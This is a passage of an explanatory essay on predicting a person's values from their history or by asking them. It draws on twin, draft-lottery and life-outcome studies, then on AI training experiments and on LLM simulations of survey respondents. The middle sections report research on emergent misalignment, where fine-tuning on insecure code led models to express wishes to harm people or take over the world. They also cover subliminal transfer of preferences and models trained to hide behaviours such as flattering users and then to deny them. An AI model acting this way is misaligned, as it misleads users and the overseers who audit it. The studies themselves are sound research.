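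The fish could still have had slightly different experiences, because their tanks were only nearly identical. In a process like Pólya's urn, a difference too small for anyone to record would be enough to make them diverge. Either way, the researchers controlled genes and environment more tightly than anyone could with people, and they still couldn't have predicted how each fish would turn out.

How a fish swims is very different from how Ana weighs her father against her career. People also have language, and can notice a tendency in themselves and decide to resist it. The experiment makes it plausible that some of the variation in human values attributed to the non-shared environment is due to chance that no biography would record, but it doesn't show whether this is 5% of that variation or most of it.

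### Stability over the years

Adults' value priorities seem to be fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed New Zealanders for three years and found that those who rated a value higher than other people did at the start mostly still did so at the end. If priorities changed every few months, there would be little point in tracing them to someone's childhood.

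Stability of this kind makes old answers useful. If ratings three years apart correlated at 0.7, a rating from three years ago would put someone in the correct half of the population 75% of the time. It would be a much better predictor than a parent's rating or any polygenic score available for values.

People can also keep much the same position relative to others in a group while everyone changes. In the German study, parents rated self-direction and security higher than children did, hedonism much lower, and benevolence almost the same. Such gaps may come from age, from having a family to support or from growing up in a different generation, which a single survey can't separate. Kandler and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people adapted their priorities to their experiences. So Ana's answers at 25 would probably be a good guide to her answers at 30, unless something happened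 in between that mattered as much as her mother's illness.

### The Vietnam draft lottery

It is usually hard to show that an event changed someone's outlook, because the people who experience it already differ from those who don't. The Vietnam draft lottery avoided this problem. In December 1969 the United States government randomly assigned a number to each birth date, and it called up men with low numbers first. The highest number called was 195.

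Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, used a survey that interviewed high school seniors in 1965 and again after the Vietnam draft lottery. Men with low lottery numbers, which made them more likely to be drafted, had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. The lottery number had a larger effect on their attitudes than the party they had identified with as teenagers. Military service did not explain the effect, so facing the draft seems to have been enough to change their attitudes.

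Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024) compare this study with others in *Supplementary Material For "The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes"*. The study included only 260 men, and the effects appeared only among those bound for college. By the 1980s and 1990s, the differences in views on the Vietnam War remained, but those in general ideology had shrunk. Men who had switched parties tended to stay with their new one.

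Other studies disagree about the long-term effects and even about the direction of the immediate ones. In one study of students, men with safer lottery numbers were more likely to want a quick withdrawal from Vietnam, but in another by the same three researchers, the men at risk were more likely to want it. For *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (2018), Green, Davenport and Hanson surveyed men between 2014 and 2016 and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of political attitudes. Voter registration records showed no difference in party either. An immediate effect on some young men is credible, since Erikson and Stoker had interviews from before the lottery, but a permanent effect on most of them is not.

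A real and sizeable effect can still be nearly useless for predicting what one man thinks. Suppose that 55% of men with low numbers opposed the war, compared with 40% of men with high numbers, and that the two groups were equally large. Guessing each man's view from his number would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for guessing that nobody opposed the war. The lottery would have changed many men's minds, but knowing a man's number would improve the guess by only five percentage points.

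People's political attitudes can change without their values changing. A student who had always cared most about his own future might have supported the war while other people were fighting it, then opposed it once a low draft lottery number meant he was likely to be called up.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

A biographer would have thousands of facts rather than a single lottery number, and the Fragile Families Challenge tested how much that many facts help. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000, and asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15 from data collected up to age 9. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report that 160 teams took part, many of them using machine learning. The best predictions were not very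 accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique used to make the prediction.

The teams had 12,942 variables about each child, and the best model explained 19% of the variation in school grades. If grades and predictions were normally distributed, this model would place a child in the correct half of the class 64% of the time. The other outcomes were also hard to predict, though *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing scores across them. Some outcomes were rarer than others; in the training data, 6% of families had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff.

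To find out why the models did so badly, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the expected error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

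Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything recorded about the child, and f̂(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in Y among children with identical records, which no algorithm can reduce without different data. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true mean of Y for children with that record.

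The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the data ended. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The cause could also be trivial. Charles did well in online school when he worked at the dining room table. In the term whose grades were being predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15.

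The survey missed other facts that could have been recorded at the time, or recorded them crudely. It didn't cover the elderly neighbour who got Lola ready for school every morning. Hennessey's mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, which put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant.

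More questions would have captured some of this, but they would also have increased the learning error. Even with only 1,000 variables, a model that lets every pair interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 children to learn from. A biographer of Ana has the same problem in an extreme form, because they can collect any number of details but have only one person to learn from.

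The explanations from the interviews should be treated with some caution, because families who know how things turned out can usually find an event to blame. Lundberg and colleagues kept the child's grades from the main interviewer, but they couldn't keep them from the family. The researchers' mathematical argument doesn't depend on any one explanation being right.

Grades, evictions and layoffs are different from a person's values. Charles, for example, may have cared about school just as much in the basement as in the dining room. Values could be easier to predict than grades, because they don't depend on one term's temptations, or harder, because nobody records them as reliably. The Challenge shows that abundant data about a childhood can leave most of what happens a few years later unexplained, and the same might well be true of a person's values.

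Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier when the time horizon is very short or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts the later one. For values, that earlier measurement would normally be the person's own answers, and a forecast based on them is no longer an inference from causes alone.

### life2vec

A Danish project made better predictions with much more data. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on national records of health, work, income and residence for millions of people, arranged as sequences of events, somewhat like sentences. Life2vec predicted which people would die within the next few years better than existing methods did, and it predicted some answers to personality questions better than chance.

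This is consistent with the Challenge. Training on millions of cases greatly reduces learning error, and age and illness are strong predictors of who will die soon. No equally informative predictors are known for grades at 15, or for which value someone ranks first. Lundberg and colleagues also suspect that administrative records may be less useful for many predictions than survey questions chosen for the purpose.

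The personality result is the closest of these to values, and the researchers needed questionnaire answers from some of the people in the records to get it. Predicting values would require the same. The registers might show that Ana left university at nineteen and that her mother died soon afterwards, but a model could learn what priorities people with such a record usually have only if enough of them had stated theirs.

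## Trained AI models, whose history is on record

The developers of an AI model can keep every text they train it on, the order of those texts and the exact training procedure, whereas nobody has a record of everything that happens to a person. Developers can also retrain the model with one thing changed, which nobody can do with Ana. Researchers can therefore use models to test how far a known history determines an agent's dispositions, meaning what it tends to say and do in particular situations.

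Trained AI models are an imperfect stand-in for people. A language model has no body or inborn drives, and it learns from far more text than anyone could read, much of it by people who already had values. In most of the experiments below, researchers fine-tune a finished model, which means they briefly train it further on one kind of data, unlike most upbringings. It is also unclear whether models have values in the sense that Ana does. When a model names the owl as its favourite animal, it may only have a habit of giving that answer. So the experiments can show that something happens in one kind of learning system, but not how often it happens in people.

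### Evolution or a lifetime

How much we can learn about people from AI models depends partly on what the models' training resembles. Many writers compare it to evolution. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Yudkowsky concludes from this that training a system hard on one objective needn't make it pursue that objective.

Pope thinks AI training is more like a human lifetime than like evolution. Training changes a model's circuitry directly, much as experience changes a brain, whereas evolution changes only genes. Once a person's learning machinery, reward circuits and environment are known, evolution adds no further information about that person's values. Researchers can also observe billions of human lives but only one human evolution. Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral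 human had the concept. He originally gave human learning about 60% of the weight as evidence about how AI systems acquire goals, and evolution 4%. He later gave considerably more weight to results from machine learning itself.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. They see the same pattern in people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Ancestral humans had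 no concept of genetic fitness, but the coin was on the screen in every level, so a learner can fail to adopt the rewarded goal even when that goal is visible.

Pope could accept this, because he claims that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding, not that people pursue reward itself. He thinks most people would refuse to press a button that maximised their reward if it also killed a relative. The agent's habit of running right fits Pope's claim, but seeking coins would have fitted it equally well. A lifetime is probably the better comparison, but it leaves open which of the things that accompanied reward a learner will come to value.

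### One training record, two possible goals

Even a complete record of the CoinRun agent's training could fit both goals, just as ancestral life fitted two motives for looking after a baby. Langosco and colleagues found other examples. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were two chests for every key. When keys later outnumbered chests two to one, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

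Agents trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run, behaved in the same way. So the history and the type of learner together fixed the goal fairly reliably. But the researchers couldn't identify the goal from the history alone and had to run the agent to find out which one it had learned. They suspect that such agents tend to learn whichever goal is simpler for them or gives more frequent feedback.

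A small change in the history can make a large difference. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably. Likewise, the most informative episodes in Ana's life for a biographer would be the rare ones in which her possible priorities favoured different choices. The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst shortfall from the best achievable result. In practice, current methods based on the second objective reduced the problem but did not always reach the ideal solution.

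### Preferences hidden in numbers

Anyone who studied the CoinRun levels could at least have listed the two possible goals. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to anticipate. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

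1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any response that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these responses. A control student learned from the numbers of a model without the instruction.
4. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

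For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than the control student did. The effect was stronger for politicians. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

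The numbers must carry some information about the teacher's preference, or the student could not acquire it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found part of this information in how often each number occurred. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only the frequencies of its first numbers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. But even someone who noticed that 417, for example, appeared unusually often would need to know a great deal about the student to infer a preference for owls.

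The direction of the effect isn't reliable either. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favoured them, and a model called Ministral hardly changed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Students can also learn more complicated dispositions from numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on data that contained no names or French learned to switch to French after a female name.

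Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Tang and colleagues have since shown that the effect can occur without a shared base model, although sharing one makes it much stronger when students learn from numbers. The table shows the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student, and the typical increase among those students.

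| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, same texts in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in only a few percent. But when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of the numbers it produced, students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage.

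The models in the second row of the table are the closest parallel to two people who have the same experiences in a different order. They began with identical weights and were trained on the same texts, but the difference in order greatly weakened the effect.

Chance and context also matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the random choices made while the teacher generated its numbers mattered much more than those made while the student learned from them, and that the new disposition often appeared only in familiar contexts. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given its usual opening instructions, but in only 13% without them, close to its original 9%. They attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. However, Tang and colleagues produced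 the effect in a small model by training all of its weights, which counts against this explanation.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training data can also produce dispositions that its subject doesn't suggest, even when people can read the data and see what it is about. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions chosen afterwards to show interesting behaviour, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions chosen in advance.

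Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared how the two completed neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of the DeepSeek model wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about taking a gun and going after the person. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds tested, and three others showed it with one.

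On a ten-point scale, the insecure-code version of a Llama model scored 0.99 points worse than the secure-code version with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction, so the results aren't strong evidence that chance decides the outcome. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how much chance contributes.

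The amount of training mattered more clearly. With both seeds, DeepSeek had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was detectable. This difference in timing would not show up in a record of what the model was trained on that left out how long it was trained.

A record that began with the fine-tuning could leave out important influences from earlier training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal patterns that could cause misaligned answers. Among the web documents associated with those patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination. A plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens something the model had already learned from fiction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that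 a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The same team also produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on real people's answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers had the larger effect, but even the most upvoted ones had some, which hardly anyone reading them would have expected.

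Models trained on different material can also end up behaving similarly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

Even researchers who control the whole history can misjudge which part of it mattered. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. This was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

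### Forecasting a disposition from the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict, before training, how a dataset would change a model. The datasets appeared harmless, but training on them shifted models' preferences. Keyword searches found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when it judged the data by its meaning. The researchers' method runs the data through the untrained model, averages the model's internal activity, and adds that average to its activity while it answers questions. The table shows how often one Qwen model named each favourite.

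| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts were good. The third got the direction right but missed almost all of the change, and the fourth got the direction wrong. These figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result.

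Wang and colleagues had both the training data and the model that would learn from it, which is far more than any biographer has. Researchers can still find out dependably how a model turns out by training it and looking at the result, but a biographer can't raise Ana again to see what she comes to value.

### Asking the model

Because reading the history works so poorly, researchers have also tried asking the models. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without describing those choices as risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models still described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

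An experiment in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) is closer to Ana's problem because it concerned how much weight a model gives to competing considerations. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices about homes, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light counts compared with quiet surroundings. Both models could report the weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions they had not been fine-tuned to make.

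Self-reports are much less accurate about tendencies that nobody instilled for an experiment. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models and variants to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Their predictions of which situations would produce more of the behaviour barely correlated with the results (0.04 on average). Asking about AI systems in general worked better, with a correlation of 0.16. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

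Blandfort and Pawar then compared self-prediction directly with reading a record. They showed each model how it had behaved in other situations, which raised the correlation to 0.19. A separate model given the same record reached 0.28. This result favours the record over introspection, but the record consisted of past behaviour, not the training that caused it. It was closer to a friend's memory of Ana's decisions than to a biographer's notes on what had happened to her.

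*Looking Inward* (2024) found the opposite: models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. But its models had been trained to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training helped only with the behaviour it covered and also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it used to behave. The conflicting results are consistent if models can report a strong, simple tendency from recent training but have little special knowledge of how they behave across many ordinary situations.

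A model can also learn to deny a tendency it could otherwise describe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models often admitted these when asked, until further training taught them not to. Investigators could also find a behaviour more easily if the model had learned it from documents describing it rather than from demonstrations of it.

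Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing inference from a model's history with asking the model. They trained a hidden objective into a model and had four teams look for it, some with access to its weights and training data and some without. Three of the four teams succeeded, but the results don't show how much the training data helped, because the teams that had it also had the weights. A cleaner test would give one team only the training data and let another only question the model.

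## Asking the person: methods and measured accuracy

We can't rerun Ana's childhood, but we can ask her what she values. Methods of asking differ mainly in who decides what she talks about. With a questionnaire, the researcher chooses the topics in advance. In an open interview, Ana chooses much of what to discuss. In newer methods, a language model chooses each question after processing her last answer.

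### Questionnaires and open interviews

In a value questionnaire, everyone responds to the same items on the same scale, so a researcher can say that Ana rates benevolence higher than most people do. The cross-national comparisons and the twin studies used surveys of this kind.

But people can mean different things by the same rating. Klingefjord and colleagues show three of their values cards that would all count as honesty. One is about qualifying a claim to match the evidence, another is about noticing how one's words could be misread, and the third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. People with these three values might all give honesty the top score. An AI system given only the score couldn't determine whether to add a caveat, rephrase a sentence or speak more bluntly.

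Ratings also allow ties, so Ana could give family and achievement the same top mark. In a ranking, she would have to choose between those two general words, but not between her father and this job.

An open interview lets people bring up what they consider important, including things a questionnaire would not ask about. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults using a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The script begins by asking for the person's life story, from childhood through education and family to any major events. Later questions cover topics such as race, religion and experiences of arrest. One participant described years of depression at school after a head injury, and named a Pink Floyd album as what had made them feel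 understood.

### Letting a language model choose the questions

Interviews used to require trained interviewers, and researchers then had to code the transcripts by hand. Park and colleagues automated the interviewing as follows:

1. The program reads a scripted question aloud and transcribes the answer.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, adds short notes on what it has learned about the person.
3. The model compares the notes and the latest part of the conversation with what the question was supposed to find out.
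4. It then writes a follow-up question or moves on to the next scripted one, within a time limit.

If someone says they were born in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, the program might ask about their favourite trails. If it asks about someone's job and they say they are a dentist, it moves on. On average, it asked 82 follow-up questions in addition to the 99 in the script.

In a pilot with 25 automated interviews and 10 by human interviewers, the two kinds of transcript were equally useful for predicting survey answers. The comparison was small and didn't isolate how much the follow-up questions contributed.

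The program checks whether a question has been answered but doesn't consider which question would be most informative, as someone trying to learn Ana's priority quickly would need to. If 95% of people in her position would say that they care about their father, asking Ana whether she does provides at most 0.29 bits on average. Such people might be evenly divided on whether they would still turn down the job if a cousin moved in with their father, so asking Ana this could provide up to one bit.

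### From an opinion to the consideration behind it

People often answer questions about values with a rule or a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues designed their interview to get past this. Each of their 500 American participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and another asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot then tried to find out what they themselves paid attention to in such situations. It could ask about:

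- similar choices they had made
- the good thing that their rule was supposed to protect
- a time when they had lived by the value
- someone they admired for living by it

The chatbot was instructed to check that each consideration mattered to the person for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. It then showed the person a values card, which they could correct.

The paper includes a full transcript of the chatbot's conversation with a woman who chose the abortion question. She first replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she cited the commandment against killing. It then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She said she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was in college and "more concerned about myself". In response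 to further questions, she said she had been scared and hadn't fully considered the outcome, and that she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She refused again, received a similar assurance, and then agreed, but still "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

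The questions led the woman from a slogan to an experience that a questionnaire would probably have missed. But the card leaves out nearly everything about that experience that would help a model talk to a frightened student, and is close to what she first said. It also omits her condition about Christians and lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned. One possible reason is that the system shows people an existing card when it judges that someone else has already expressed the same value. The assurance was also misleading, because the cards went into a shared collection that the researchers wanted to use for training models.

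The method did well by the researchers' own measures. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. About 89% felt well represented, and people whose first message sounded ideological felt no less represented than others. Among people whose card the system had merged with a similar one, 95% said the merged version represented them well.

These results show that people accept the cards, but they might also accept cards general enough to suit almost anyone. One test gives some reason to suspect that the cards are that general. Participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply to their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally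 mean that the cards contain little that is specific to any situation, although the system had already selected cards resembling the participant's own value. A stricter test would be to have people pick out their own card from several similar ones, or to use the cards to predict people's behavior.

The judgements about which of two values is wiser have a similar weakness. Participants read a story in which someone moved from one value to the other, and said whether that person had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because of how the stories were told.

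### How often people agree with themselves

To judge how well someone's answers can be predicted, we need to know how stable they are. Park and colleagues' participants took the same surveys again two weeks after the first round. They gave the same answer 79.5% of the time on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. About 28% of those who completed the first round did not complete the second, and those who did may be more careful than average.

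Few attitudes should change in two weeks, so much of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness, mood or the lack of a settled view. Some questions are also harder to answer consistently. The questions with less stable answers over two weeks tended to be less reliable in earlier surveys that questioned people two years apart.

In a simple model, every question has two possible answers, and people give the one that reflects their lasting view with probability p, independently each time they are asked. A person's two answers to the same question then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 79.5% when p is about 0.88. If both views were equally common, one answer would provide 0.48 bits about the lasting view, compared with the 0.28 bits assumed for Ana's answer in the invented example.

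The estimate is too high, because someone who remembers their first answer, or is too embarrassed to tell the truth either time, will be consistent without being any more accurate.

This also means that people's agreement with themselves doesn't necessarily limit how accurately their answers can be predicted. In this model, someone who knew every lasting view perfectly would predict 88% of the answers, because only the answer being predicted would be noisy, whereas a retest compares two noisy answers. If people instead answered some questions at random and all the others with perfect consistency, the limit would be 79.5%.

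### Predicting the answers of 1,052 people

Park and colleagues instructed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to answer as a participant would, using one source of information about that person at a time. The sources were a demographic profile (political ideology, party, race, gender and age), a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, their other survey answers, their interview transcript, and the transcript and survey answers together.

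The model never received the answer it had to predict. The researchers also excluded 27 survey questions that closely matched an interview question, such as whether the participant's mother worked while they were growing up.

Participants also took a personality test and played five games for real money. For both, the table gives the average size of the error, so lower is better.

| Basis of prediction | Survey answers correct | Error, personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Error, games (scale of 0 to 1) |
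|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Commonest or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey questions, the model using the demographic profile did barely better than guessing the most common answer to each question. That comparison is a little harsh, because the most common answers came from the participants' own data, which the model didn't have. On the questions that also appeared in the public 2022 survey, guessing that survey's most common answers scored 56.3%.

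The interview and survey together closed 12.4 of the 19.1 percentage points between the accuracy of predictions from demographics and people's own consistency, or about 65%. But the model was predicting answers from the same round as the survey answers it had received, and a passing mood could have affected both. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the answers from two weeks later, accuracy was 70.7% with both sources and 60.3% with demographics, so self-reports closed about 54% of the gap. This figure is fairer because people's own consistency was also measured by comparing first-round answers with second-round answers.

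The study's 2024 version, which used an older model, reported 85% for the interviews. That figure was accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers predicted correctly. The same calculation on the current averages would give the combined sources about 92%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%.

The model seldom found the answers stated outright in the interviews. According to labels that Claude Opus 5.5 itself produced for 200 participants, the transcripts stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied the answers to 41.4%. For social and moral attitudes, the questions closest to values, these figures were 1% and 24%. For example, the model inferred one participant's view on school prayer from the remark that nobody should "impose their principles or morals on you". Even when the model found an answer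 neither stated nor implied, accuracy was about five points higher with the interview than with demographics.

Interviews were more useful for questions about work, religion, class and well-being, while the other survey answers were more useful for attitudes. Combining them raised accuracy by about three points over either alone, which is a reason to use both when trying to learn a person's values.

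A much shorter interview might be nearly as good. Randomly removing four-fifths of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the advantage over demographics. However, a random fifth of a two-hour interview still touches on many topics, so a 24-minute conversation that never got beyond someone's childhood could do worse. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from the content of people's answers rather than their wording.

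Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Its accuracy was 75.2% when it was given interviews and surveys but only 62.2% when it was given demographics, so better training could do little to make up for the information missing from demographics.

Given only a demographic profile, the model mostly gave generic answers. They matched the answers it gave with no information about anyone 75% of the time, and the actual participant's answers 61% of the time. When the model also had the interview and survey, its answers matched the participant's 73% of the time and the no-information answers 64% of the time. Demographic simulations also tied people's opinions too closely to their political ideology. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.57 among the simulated people and 0.26 among the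 real ones. Combining the sources reduced it to 0.38. A system that inferred Ana's values from her politics would probably overestimate how much her politics reveal about her other views.

Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Their preregistered plan covered the interview, demographic and self-description conditions, but not the survey or combined ones. The advantage of interviews over demographics on the survey questions is large and appeared with both the old and the new model, so it is unlikely to depend on choices made in the revision.

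### Choices with money at stake

The games are the part of the study most like Ana's problem, because players have to give up one thing for another. In the dictator game, for example, a participant divides $5 between themselves and a stranger, who has no say. In the public goods game, four people each get $4 and decide how much of it to put into a common fund. The researchers double the fund and split it equally among the four.

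Neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions here. Every simulation was about as inaccurate as guessing the average choice, and the two that used survey answers tracked individuals' patterns of choices less closely than demographics did. There was also less room to improve on that guess than in the surveys, because even people's own choices two weeks later gave an average error of 0.21, not far below the 0.28 from guessing the average.

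Part of the problem was that the model made simulated people maximise their earnings more than the real ones did. Training on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly because the model then predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. The interviews may also have contained little relevant information, since the model found a basis for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

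This result suggests that someone who can predict a person's opinions may not be able to predict their trade-offs. It is limited evidence about larger trade-offs, though, because dividing $5 with a stranger is very different from giving up a job for a parent.

### History on both sides of the comparison

The study does not test causal history against asking, because its demographic data cover very little of a person's history and include some self-reports. The data contain nothing about a person's parents, schooling, illnesses or losses, but they do include ideology and party, which people reported when asked about their politics.

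The interview begins by asking for a causal history. Ana would probably answer its first question by describing how she left university to nurse her mother. If the model then predicted her views on family correctly, it would be partly because of the event and partly because Ana mentioned it and explained what it meant to her. Removing a random part of the transcript doesn't separate the two, because it removes events and opinions together. A better test would divide each interview into what happened to the person and what they think, give the model equal amounts of each separately, and compare the predictions.

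The length of an account seems to matter as well as its source. The paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves were no more useful than demographics for predicting survey answers. Park and colleagues quote one by a 20-year-old from New York City that mentions sports, travel, family and friends in terms that would fit many people.

Predicting a person's answers is also different from finding their values. The survey asks about attitudes but also about facts, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. Even a correct prediction about a moral question may rest on what people with similar opinions usually say, without identifying what this person cares about.

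### The same people described in two ways

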